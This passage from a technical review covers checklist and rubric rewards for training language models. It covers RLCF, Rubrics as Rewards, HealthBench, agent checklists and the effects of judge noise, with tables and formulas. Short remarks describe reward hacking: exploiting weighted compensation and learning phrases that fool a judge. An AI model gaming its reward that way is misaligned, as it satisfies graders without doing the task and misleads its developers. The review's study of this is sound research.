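The biggest improvement, in atomicity from 68% to 90%, appears only in the researchers' manual review of 50 instructions. GPT-4o found almost no compound items in either set. The two reviews also differ on comprehensiveness, where GPT-4o rated the direct lists higher, although the paper says that their results agree in direction. The candidate-based lists did better overall in both reviews, and training on them produced a model that scored higher on most of the benchmarks. The candidate answers come from small models, so a stronger policy may fail in ways that these answers don't show.

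Neither method helps if the model writing the list doesn't have the right answer. Gunjal and colleagues therefore gave the model a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 items. One of their questions concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 mEq of bicarbonate, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The checklist has separate items for using the formula, recommending the smaller dose and explaining the difference. A list written from the question alone could easily have rewarded a response that recommended the full 780 mEq.

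The same team compared sources of items by training policies on health questions and testing them on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. The policy trained with items based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for items that a model wrote without reference answers and 34.8% for items written by physicians. The scores for physicians' items and items based on reference answers are too close to rank one above the other.

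A reference answer doesn't guarantee good items, though. In a science example from the same work, the reference is one sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The checklist has seven items, so most must come from the question or from the list-writing model's own knowledge. The question contains the word "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the model copied it into a 4-point item that requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility.

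Human experts can supply knowledge that no reference answer contains, but they are expensive. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 items, about ten for each of its 5,000 conversations. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta had the same person write each prompt and its items (up to 20), so that the items would match what the writer meant. Other people then reviewed the lists over several rounds. This process is too slow for a large training set, so the team trained a model on a small number of expert-written lists and used it to write the rest.

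### Programs and judges

Once the checklist is written, RLCF uses a model to decide whether a short program could check each item exactly. A program can answer "Does the generated text contain any Arabic?" by looking for characters in Unicode's Arabic ranges, but it can't check exactly whether a course outline includes two mid-term exams and a final, because an outline can express this in many ways. The instructions advise the model to decline to write a program about 95% of the time and leave the item to a "reliable and cheap" human expert, who is actually a judge model.

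The judge scores every item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, even when the item has a program. The developers average 25 such scores to reduce noise. If the item has a program, they average its result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. Unlike a strict checklist, RLCF can therefore give an answer partial credit on a single item.

Language model judges are unreliable at counting letters, which is trivial for a program, but a program that looks for surface features can't detect whether the text makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to translate a greeting into Spanish. The program gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of Spanish words, other languages and stray symbols, while the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

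Verifiability is a matter of degree. Even the 100-word limit on the landlord email can be checked exactly only after deciding whether "twenty-one" is one word or two. Checking whether the email says that the boiler is broken takes some reading, but people would rarely disagree about the answer. They would disagree more often about whether the email is polite.

Verifiability also depends on the grader. When Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of grader on their propositions, average accuracy was 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%, from smallest to largest. The smallest did worse than chance, so an item that is safe to use with the largest grader could be useless with the smallest.

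The most exact checklists are the verifiable rewards used for mathematics and code. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is a checklist with one item, which a program checks against the known answer.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

The most common aggregation rule is the weighted fraction. If $v_i$ is the verdict on item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

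With equal weights, this is the share of items satisfied. Many medical checklists also contain items that describe faults and carry negative weights. A verdict of 1 on such an item means that the fault is present, and only the positive weights go into the denominator:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

An all-or-nothing reward is the product of the verdicts, so it is 1 if the answer satisfies every item and 0 otherwise:

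$$r = \prod_i v_i$$

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench prompt in which a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone wants to fix their posture. One item gives 9 points for advice on relieving the strain and improving posture. Another gives 6 points for suggesting less texting and more calls. A third subtracts 5 points for not recommending professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop. In the table, these three items make up the whole list. For the weighted fraction and the all-or-nothing reward, the penalty becomes a positive item worth 5 points for including the warning.

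| What the answer contains | Weighted fraction | Negative weights | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture advice, texting tip and warning | 20/20 = 1 | 15/15 = 1 | 1 |
| Posture advice only | 9/20 = 0.45 | (9 − 5)/15 = 0.27 | 0 |
| Texting tip and warning | 11/20 = 0.55 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Warning only | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0/15 = 0 | 0 |
| None of these | 0/20 = 0 | −5/15 = −0.33 | 0 |

Under a weighted fraction, each satisfied item adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the rest of the answer, so an answer can make up for a missing item by satisfying others. Here the texting tip and the warning together add more than the posture advice the user asked for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a form of reward hacking to this kind of compensation.

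Negative weights allow the same compensation. In this example, the weighted fraction equals $(15r + 5)/20$, where $r$ is the reward with negative weights. This rescaling doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the two versions would train the policy in the same way.

The wording still matters because the judge has to say "yes" to the HealthBench penalty when the answer does *not* give the warning. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on hospital decisions, avoids this by requiring that a negative item describe something a grader can mark as present, such as "Mentions wrong medication". In the boric acid checklist, one item has a weight of −1 and says that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake. A judge taking this literally would mark a good answer as satisfying the item, and the formula would then deduct a point. For training, Gunjal and colleagues phrased such items positively and gave them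 positive weights.

The two versions stop being equivalent if the developer clips negative rewards to zero. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of each answer. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the official HealthBench protocol, which allows negative scores for individual conversations and clips only the average over all of them. In training, clipping each answer would give a reward of 0 to both the answer with only the warning and the answer with nothing useful, so the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them.

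With an all-or-nothing reward, meeting some items can't make up for failing another. This matches RLCF's definition of an acceptable answer, and He and colleagues use it to score models on AdvancedIF. However, it gives four of the five answers in the table the same score of 0. The gap between the share of items met and the share of answers that meet every item widens as lists get longer. On FollowBench, a benchmark that adds one constraint per level, the RLCF paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 87.4% of constraints at level 1, where each prompt has only one. At level 5, it met 79.0% of the constraints, but only 54.4% of its answers met all five. If failures were independent, about $0.79^5$, or 31%, of answers would meet all five, so the failures must cluster in the same answers.

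Some rules let an answer make up for failing minor items but not the most important ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum but sets it to zero if the answer fails any item marked essential, or only partly satisfies two or more of them. If the posture advice were essential, the answer with just the texting tip and the warning would drop from 0.55 to 0, while the answer with only the posture advice would keep its 0.45. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain weighted sum also ignores dependencies between items. For example, an answer can earn points for explaining a diagnosis even if the diagnosis is wrong.

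Gunjal and colleagues also tested implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole list along with the answer and gives one rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose a formula. The judge can give posture advice more weight than the other two items combined, but nobody can see the weighting, and it may change from one answer to the next. Under the definition of a checklist reward given earlier, this is a holistic score, even though the judge sees the list. It still produced the strongest policies overall in their experiments. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune.

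*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes an informal mathematical argument against giving the judge the whole list at once. Suppose a judge compares two answers on $K$ equally important items and gives a single verdict. The difference between the answers on any one item is weighted by only $1/K$, and the information the verdict gives about that item shrinks by a factor of about $K^2$. With ten items, an overall verdict gives about a hundredth as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone. The argument supports using separate verdicts to improve a particular quality, but it doesn't show that the overall score is less accurate.

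### Weights and influence

In RLCF, the model that writes the list also sets the weights. In HealthBench, experts set them, and in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, they are fitted. Gunjal and colleagues assigned a weight to each label: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

The exact weights seem to matter less than the items. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 38.8% on the HealthBench subset when trained without the labels and 37.2% when trained with them. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the items and verdicts fixed, varied how the scores were weighted and grouped, and found no consistent improvement. These results compare only weighted averages, so they don't settle whether a developer should use an all-or-nothing reward or make some items essential.

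Equal weights also don't give items equal influence, because a judge can check some items more reliably than others. Suppose a judge passes item A for 95% of the answers that satisfy it and 5% of those that don't, while for item B the figures are 60% and 40%. Satisfying A raises the expected verdict by 0.90, but satisfying B raises it by only 0.20, so A has 4.5 times as much influence on the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference the reward gain:

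$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{met}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unmet}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{met}}$ is the judge's average score on the item for answers that really satisfy it, and $\bar{s}_{\text{unmet}}$ is the average for answers that do not satisfy it. An item with weight $w$ has an effective weight of $w\Delta$. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains for yes/no verdicts averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

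Fan and colleagues rescaled the judge's unrounded scores so that every item had the same gain, using the true labels to compute the gains. The share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling also enlarges errors. In the example above, giving item B a gain of 1 would mean multiplying its scores, including the mistakes, by five. The low influence of an item that the judge can barely check is therefore partly useful. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by leaving the gains unequal and capping how far any single item could separate two answers.

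## Do checklist rewards train better models?

A checklist with clear items and sensible weights can still be no better for training than the same judge's overall score. Testing this requires training one policy with the checklist and another without it, while keeping the judge, prompts and training algorithm the same. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which introduced RLCF, includes this comparison.

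### The RLCF experiment

The 130,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, after the team removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already gone through post-training, and it generated two answers to each prompt. A judge about ten times as large, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then graded each answer with the method described earlier, which averages 25 scores per item and weights the items by importance.

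Suppose a checklist has two items with weights of 100 and 50. Answer A scores 90 and 40, and answer B scores 80 and 90. The weighted averages are 73.3 for A and 83.3 for B, so B is the preferred answer. They differ by only 10 points overall but by 50 on the second item. The team kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

RLCF uses graded verdicts and, despite its name, isn't online reinforcement learning. The judge scored only answers that the policy wrote before training began. The policy therefore had little opportunity to find answers that exploit the judge, so the results below may not carry over to long online runs.

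For comparison, the team trained the same policy on preferences from other graders. Two of these, Skywork and ArmoRM, are reward models that score well on tests of preference prediction. In the UltraFeedback setting, the 72B judge rated four fixed qualities, such as truthfulness, from 1 to 5. In the most informative comparison, the same judge received almost the same instructions but no checklist, and gave each answer 25 overall scores from 0 to 100.

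| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | – | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

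"Untrained" here means without any of this extra training. The table omits UltraFeedback's FollowBench score because the published average doesn't match the five scores it should be based on, and three of those scores are the same as in another row.

The IFEval benchmark uses programs to check whether answers follow format rules. InFoBench and FollowBench break each instruction into requirements and check them one by one, so they are close to checklists. The FollowBench column gives the share of answers that meet every requirement. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4 and picks the better one, so these two benchmarks are more independent of the training method.

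Training on the judge's scores without a checklist lowered the policy's InFoBench result from 78.1 to 76.1, while training with the same judge and a checklist raised it to 84.1. On the other four benchmarks, the policy also became slightly or clearly worse after training without a checklist and better after training with one.

One hand-picked example suggests why. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both the correct Spanish translation described earlier and the jumble of languages and symbols. With one, it gave the jumble 0. Skywork, by contrast, gave two reasonable sentences containing the word "dense" only 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6.

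### What else could explain the gain

Besides the checklist, the two versions of the judge differed in their use of programs and in how many scores they averaged. RLCF used programs, but without them it still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the judge alone. With 25 samples per item, a five-item list gives 125 scores per answer, compared with 25 for the overall rating. When the team reduced the samples to five per item, which would make the totals equal for such a list, the results on IFEval and InFoBench were about as good. The gains on FollowBench became less consistent, so some of the improvement there may come from averaging.

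The rule for choosing pairs doesn't seem to explain the gain either. When the team discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, selecting by the overall gap or by the gap on a single item made almost no difference. Discarding 90% hurt badly under both rules.

Learning from a larger model is not enough either. When the team trained the policy to imitate answers written by the 72B model, the policy's InFoBench score fell to 73.5 and its Arena-Hard score fell to 32.6.

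Checklists made grading slow, however. Training took about three hours on eight H100 processors, while grading took 92 hours with 25 samples and 40 hours with five.

### Where the checklist lost

Skywork beat RLCF on AlpacaEval, 44.8 to 36.2. Some of that lead may reflect length, but Skywork still led 41.5 to 37.1 after the benchmark corrected for it. ArmoRM and UltraFeedback also beat RLCF on the corrected score, and RLCF gained only 0.9 points over the untrained policy. On Arena-Hard, Skywork led narrowly.

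The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following detailed instructions, but not for general preference. Skywork lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench, while RLCF was the only method that helped on all five benchmarks. But some of its gains are small. On the strictest version of IFEval, which requires an answer to follow every rule without clean-up, RLCF raised the score from 72.5 to 72.6. The team attributes slight differences on IFEval to noise.

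The advantage also depends on the starting model. When training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no post-training, RLCF raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning on WildChat raised it to 55.8. On IFEval and InFoBench, RLCF did better than fine-tuning. Without the checking programs, RLCF reached 55.3 on FollowBench, although the programs had helped when training started from the instruction-tuned model. A base model may need to learn how to answer before it can benefit much from comparisons between its own answers.

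The NeurIPS version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds results showing improvements for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Both models were trained off-policy, meaning on answers they had not generated themselves.

### Better lists, better policies

How the checklists were generated affected both their quality and the trained policy. The direct method generates a checklist from the prompt alone, while the candidate-based method also uses sample answers of varying quality.

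| Training | IFEval (lenient) | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| RLCF with direct lists | 74.3 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| RLCF with candidate-based lists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

On InFoBench, the simpler, direct lists were just as good. On FollowBench, they gave only about a third of the improvement, and on IFEval they gave none. The team suggests that direct lists mostly repeat instructions the policy has already learned to use during post-training, while the sample answers show ways to fail that aren't explicit in the prompt.

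RLCF's largest improvement on FollowBench was on "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer should discuss. An example is a request to consider inflation when answering a question about how strong economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision. RLCF raised the share of fully satisfactory answers on these constraints from 60.0% to 66.4%, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. The team speculates that a checklist makes the policy attend to the whole instruction. An overall score can reward a good essay on interest rates even if it omits inflation.

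RLCF needed both the judge and the programs for this result. The content score was 55.2% with only the judge and 59.2% with only the programs. But using only the judge gave a higher score on format constraints than the full method (68.7% against 64.0%), even though programs should be best at checking format.

### Why a worse predictor can be a better teacher

RewardBench tests graders directly by measuring how often they give the higher score to the answer labelled as better in a pair. The checklist score did worse than the specialised reward models on most of the benchmark.

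| Grader | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklist score | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

The weaker predictor trained a better policy on three of the five benchmarks. This mismatch arises partly because the checklists tested on RewardBench were a weaker kind than those used in training. The model that wrote the RewardBench checklists saw no sample answers, whereas the training checklists were candidate-based.

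The safety score probably has a separate cause. If a user asks for something harmful, a checklist based on the request will tend to reward compliance, while the label favours refusal. The team says that RLCF is no substitute for safety training.

RewardBench also tests a different skill from the one training requires. DPO needs a grader to choose between two answers from the same policy, which may be similar in most respects. A grader can be poor at this even if it is very good at recognising the better of two quite different answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier studies in which a reward model's accuracy was a weak guide to how well it trained a policy, partly because training also depends on how much the rewards vary.

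Preference prediction still has some use. Skywork scored highest on RewardBench, and the policy trained with it scored highest on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which also measure preference. That policy did worse on the benchmarks that check individual requirements. A developer who cares about such requirements should probably put less weight on RewardBench, but three graders are too few to establish a general rule.

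### Rubrics as Rewards: training online

Gunjal and colleagues did use online reinforcement learning. Their policy, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy. They used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science, with an average of 7.5 items per prompt. They compared five rewards:

| Reward | What guides the judge | What the judge returns |
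|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | No list or reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Reference rating | A reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Generic checklist | The same items for every prompt | A yes or no per item |
| Explicit aggregation | Items written for the prompt | A yes or no per item |
| Implicit aggregation | Items written for the prompt | One rating from 1 to 10 |

For the generic checklist, the reward was the share of items satisfied. For explicit aggregation, it was the weighted fraction.

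Implicit aggregation did best overall. It scored up to 31% higher than direct rating on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would take a model from 40% to about 43%. Explicit aggregation also beat both the untrained base model and its instruction-tuned version. The generic checklist did poorly. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because items such as "response is concise" miss what matters for a particular prompt.

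The most successful reward in this work therefore wasn't calculated by adding up yes/no verdicts. But Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights for explicit aggregation by hand, so a better formula might have narrowed the gap.

The comparison of item sources described earlier also included three policies trained without a checklist. Training used 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and all the policies trained with a checklist used implicit aggregation.

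| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
| List written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| List written by physicians | 34.8% |
| List written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with direct rating, giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, a list written without a reference answer raised it by 8.1, and a list based on the reference answer raised it by 12.0. The list therefore helped even when the reference answer was available, but much of the gain could have come from the reference answer alone. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest list significantly surpasses reference rating, though the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

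Lists also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with lists scored between 0.250 and 0.279, while those trained with direct ratings scored between 0.220 and 0.254. The gain from lists was largest with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, at 0.047, presumably because checking whether a medical answer contains something is easier for a small model than working out what a good answer should contain.

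Scores varied by only about three points depending on which model wrote the checklists. Without reference answers, checklists from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, those from Qwen-7B-Instruct to 31.9%, and those from Qwen-32B-Instruct to 31.1%, so a larger model did not always lead to a higher score.

The HealthBench results call for some caution because the benchmark is a set of checklists and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. In the main medical experiment, physicians wrote the test items separately from the training lists, so the policy couldn't raise its score just by fitting the wording of those lists, but it could still do so by learning what this judge tends to accept. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of a real improvement because each question has one correct option, but the gain there was much smaller.

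A small training run in *Autorubric* relies even more on the checklist to measure improvement. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 prompts from AdvancedIF, with Gemini 3 Flash judging yes/no items written by experts. On 81 validation prompts, the number of answers that passed every item rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so the policy wasn't simply adding material to satisfy more items. But the reported result comes from the checkpoint that did best out of ten on those same 81 prompts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new prompts. The average training score fell in the last two of the five epochs.

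### Checklists for agents that use tools

An agent is harder to grade than a single answer, because it may hold a long conversation, search a database and call several tools before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) graded such an agent with a separate yes/no checklist for each turn, which runs from the user's message to the end of the agent's reply.

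GPT-5 wrote the checklists from existing conversations, for about $0.10 per conversation. Each item specifies what counts as a pass, which part of the agent's behaviour to examine and which other items must be satisfied first. In one example, the payments on a van exceed the user's target of $500. To get credit for the item, which has a weight of 0.2, the agent must suggest a cheaper option instead of going on to write a caption, and must already have satisfied the item on which this one depends.

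Within each turn, the weights add up to 1. If $v_{t,i}$ is 1 when the agent earns credit for item $i$ in turn $t$, the reward for a conversation with $L$ turns is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_i w_{t,i}v_{t,i}$$

An agent that earns 0.8 in one turn and 0.6 in the next therefore gets 0.7 for the conversation. Some items are required, and the conversation ends early if the agent fails one, because the user's next message wouldn't make sense.

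Zhang and colleagues also tried giving GRPO a separate advantage for each turn or step. The policy learned faster at first, but training later collapsed. Using a single advantage for the whole conversation made learning slower but more stable. They conclude that the criteria should be detailed but the reward should cover a long stretch of behaviour, because assigning it more finely adds grading errors to the updates more often.

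The team fine-tuned an 8B base model on 8,000 conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 8,000. The table compares the resulting model with one trained to imitate the second set of conversations, and with the model that judged the checklists, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time.

| Benchmark | Imitation | CM2 | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
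| τ²-Bench | 18.36 | 26.76 | 32.03 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 26.75 | 36.50 | 34.25 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.50 | 27.50 | 20.50 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.32 | 68.20 | 65.24 |

These benchmarks use their own scoring rather than CM2's checklists, so the gains can't come only from learning to satisfy the training judge's criteria. The policy also overtook the judge model on three of the four tests. A model can judge whether an agent has done the next part of a task even if it couldn't complete the task itself, especially if a stronger model wrote the checklist.

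The weaker result on τ²-Bench may be due to conversation length. Training conversations had at most 30 turns, while the benchmark can require up to 200. When the team started from a reasoning model and trained it on 5,000 synthetic examples made for τ²-Bench, the average score rose from 32.00 to 41.39. A model trained to imitate the same examples averaged only 32.81. The telecom score rose from 22.37 to 37.00, although the examples covered only the airline and retail tools.

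CM2 makes a good case that reinforcement learning with checklist rewards works better than imitation. It doesn't show that the checklist was better than another reward, because no policy in these results was trained on a holistic score from the same judge.

### Expert criteria for search queries

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tested a related reward on a narrower task: training Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts first graded roughly 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping important names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed.

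This isn't a yes/no checklist. A judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the same four criteria apply to every question. The team divided the grades by 2, took a weighted average, and blended it with a score for the documents that the rewrite retrieved:

$$R = aR_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)R_{\text{expert}}$$

With $a = 0.85$, a rewrite that scores 0.6 for retrieval and 0.8 on the experts' criteria gets a reward of 0.63. The next table shows how often the search system returned a document containing the answer in its first 3 or 10 results. The last column gives the share of GRPO groups in which the rewards were not all equal, measured before training.

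| Reward | Top 3 | Top 10 | Groups with reward spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.91% | 83.32% | – |
| Yes/no retrieval reward | 67.96% | 80.82% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 71.94% | 81.96% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval and expert criteria, $a=0.85$ | 74.00% | 83.94% | 44.6% |

Bansal and colleagues' best version gained 2.1 points in the top 3 and 0.6 points in the top 10 over searching with the original question. They emphasise a larger improvement of about 6 percentage points, but that is relative to the yes/no reward, which made search worse than using the original question.

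The graded retrieval reward increased the share of useful groups more than sixfold without improving search over the original questions. Adding the expert criteria changed that share only slightly but improved the results. The content of the criteria therefore seems to have mattered more here than the extra reward spread. The experiment didn't test an overall rating from the judge in place of the four criteria, so part of the benefit might come from using any judge that takes a query's meaning into account.

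Besides measuring retrieval, the team checked the gains independently by having a separate model answer the questions from the retrieved documents. Two judges not used in training then rated the answers without seeing the criteria. With three documents per question, the average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755, and three different values of $a$ gave nearly the same result. The improvement is small but doesn't depend on the training judge. The team works at Vanguard, an investment company, but tested the method on Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, so the results don't establish how well it works on financial documents.

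### What developers report using

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced conventional scalar reward models with training data that includes rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The report's description doesn't specify yes/no items, so the rubrics may not be strict checklists.

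*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on models for agents, describes a reward closer to yes/no. Its developers combine rubrics that apply across tasks with rubrics for particular tasks. They also use rules to check exact requirements, and fall back on a judge when a rule-based check fails to run. In their experiments, they converted both kinds of reward to 0 or 1. They identify computing generative rewards as a main bottleneck when training at scale, which fits the long grading times in RLCF.

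The evidence for other developers is less direct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists OpenAI's 2024 method, Deliberative Alignment, among those that apply one fixed set of principles to every prompt. That makes it closer to a constitution than to a checklist. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the model of that name, describes a mixture of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models for general reinforcement learning, which doesn't necessarily involve a checklist. Its developers chose the mixture because they found outcome reward models less noisy than generative ones but easier to exploit.

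## Judge noise: when averaging many verdicts gives a steadier reward

"Reward variance" can mean either judge noise or reward spread. Judge noise is variation in the reward for a single answer, caused by errors or randomness in the judging. Reward spread is variation in reward between different answers to the same prompt. Judge noise makes the updates less reliable, but GRPO needs reward spread to learn.

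Suppose a judge grades one answer three times and gives it 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then grades another three times and gives it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The variation within each set is judge noise, and the difference between the averages, 0.7 and 0.3, is reward spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) calls the spread "reward variance". It proves that if a reward model gives the starting policy's answers nearly equal rewards, training raises both the measured and the true reward slowly.

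Most training runs grade each answer once, so the rewards mix real differences between answers with judge noise. If the noise doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, the variance of the rewards in a group is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the noise. When rewards vary widely in the training logs, most of that variation may therefore be noise.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work out how often noise reverses an update. Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance of the true rewards in a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. For an answer one standard deviation from the mean of a group of $G$ answers, the chance that GRPO pushes its probability in the right direction is

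$$\Pr(\text{right direction}) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot \text{SNR}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, the chance is 98% if the spread is four times the noise, 86% if they are equal and 70% if the spread is a quarter of the noise. Most answers lie closer to the mean than this one, so GRPO gets their direction wrong more often.

### What random errors do to training

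Policies can learn from very noisy rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a judge that passes or fails whole answers and makes random mistakes. In their model, the direction of learning depends on the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. For a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the difference is 0.6. If the difference is positive, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would have with a perfect judge, but takes longer. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards and found that the direction of learning switched at zero, as predicted.

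Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that random errors mostly slow learning. The errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, as it is in practice, or when a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions and reversed the rewards on 40% of them. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

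The type of mistake matters too. Rad and colleagues compared two judges with the same index of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 with the judge whose mistakes were mostly failing good answers, 14.6 with the judge whose mistakes were mostly passing bad ones, and 20.8 with a perfect judge.

Averaging verdicts helps with errors that don't depend on what the answer contains. If a phrase leads the judge to wrongly approve an answer, the policy can learn to use that phrase, and averaging won't remove the error.

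### Averaging the verdicts

Suppose the judge says yes to item $k$ with probability $\mu_k$. The verdict $v_k$ is 0 or 1, so its variance is $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $\mu_k$ is one half. If the verdicts on $K$ items are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Dividing the sum by $K$ to get an average divides the variance by $K^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\right) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

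*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives averaging over many verdicts as the main reason to expect a steadier reward from a checklist. With eight items, the variance of the average is at most 0.031 (standard deviation 0.18), while a single pass/fail verdict on the whole answer can have a variance of 0.25 (standard deviation 0.5).

A developer could also ask for the overall verdict eight times and average the results, for the same number of judge calls. But this removes only the noise that changes when the judge runs again, which can be small. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a judge grade ten fixed pieces of reasoning ten times each, and the repeated verdicts on rubric items agreed at a rate of 0.983. Zheng and colleagues found no variation when Gemini 3 Flash graded identical travel plans repeatedly with its randomness turned off. But the scores varied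 when they reworded or reordered the plans without changing the content, with variances of up to 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 10. RLCF's 25 samples per item can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Different items test different things, so the judge may get one wrong and the next one right.

Unequal weights reduce the benefit. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the effective number of items as

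$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For example, a ten-item list with one item of weight 100 and nine of weight 10 reduces independent noise only as much as 3.3 equally weighted items would.

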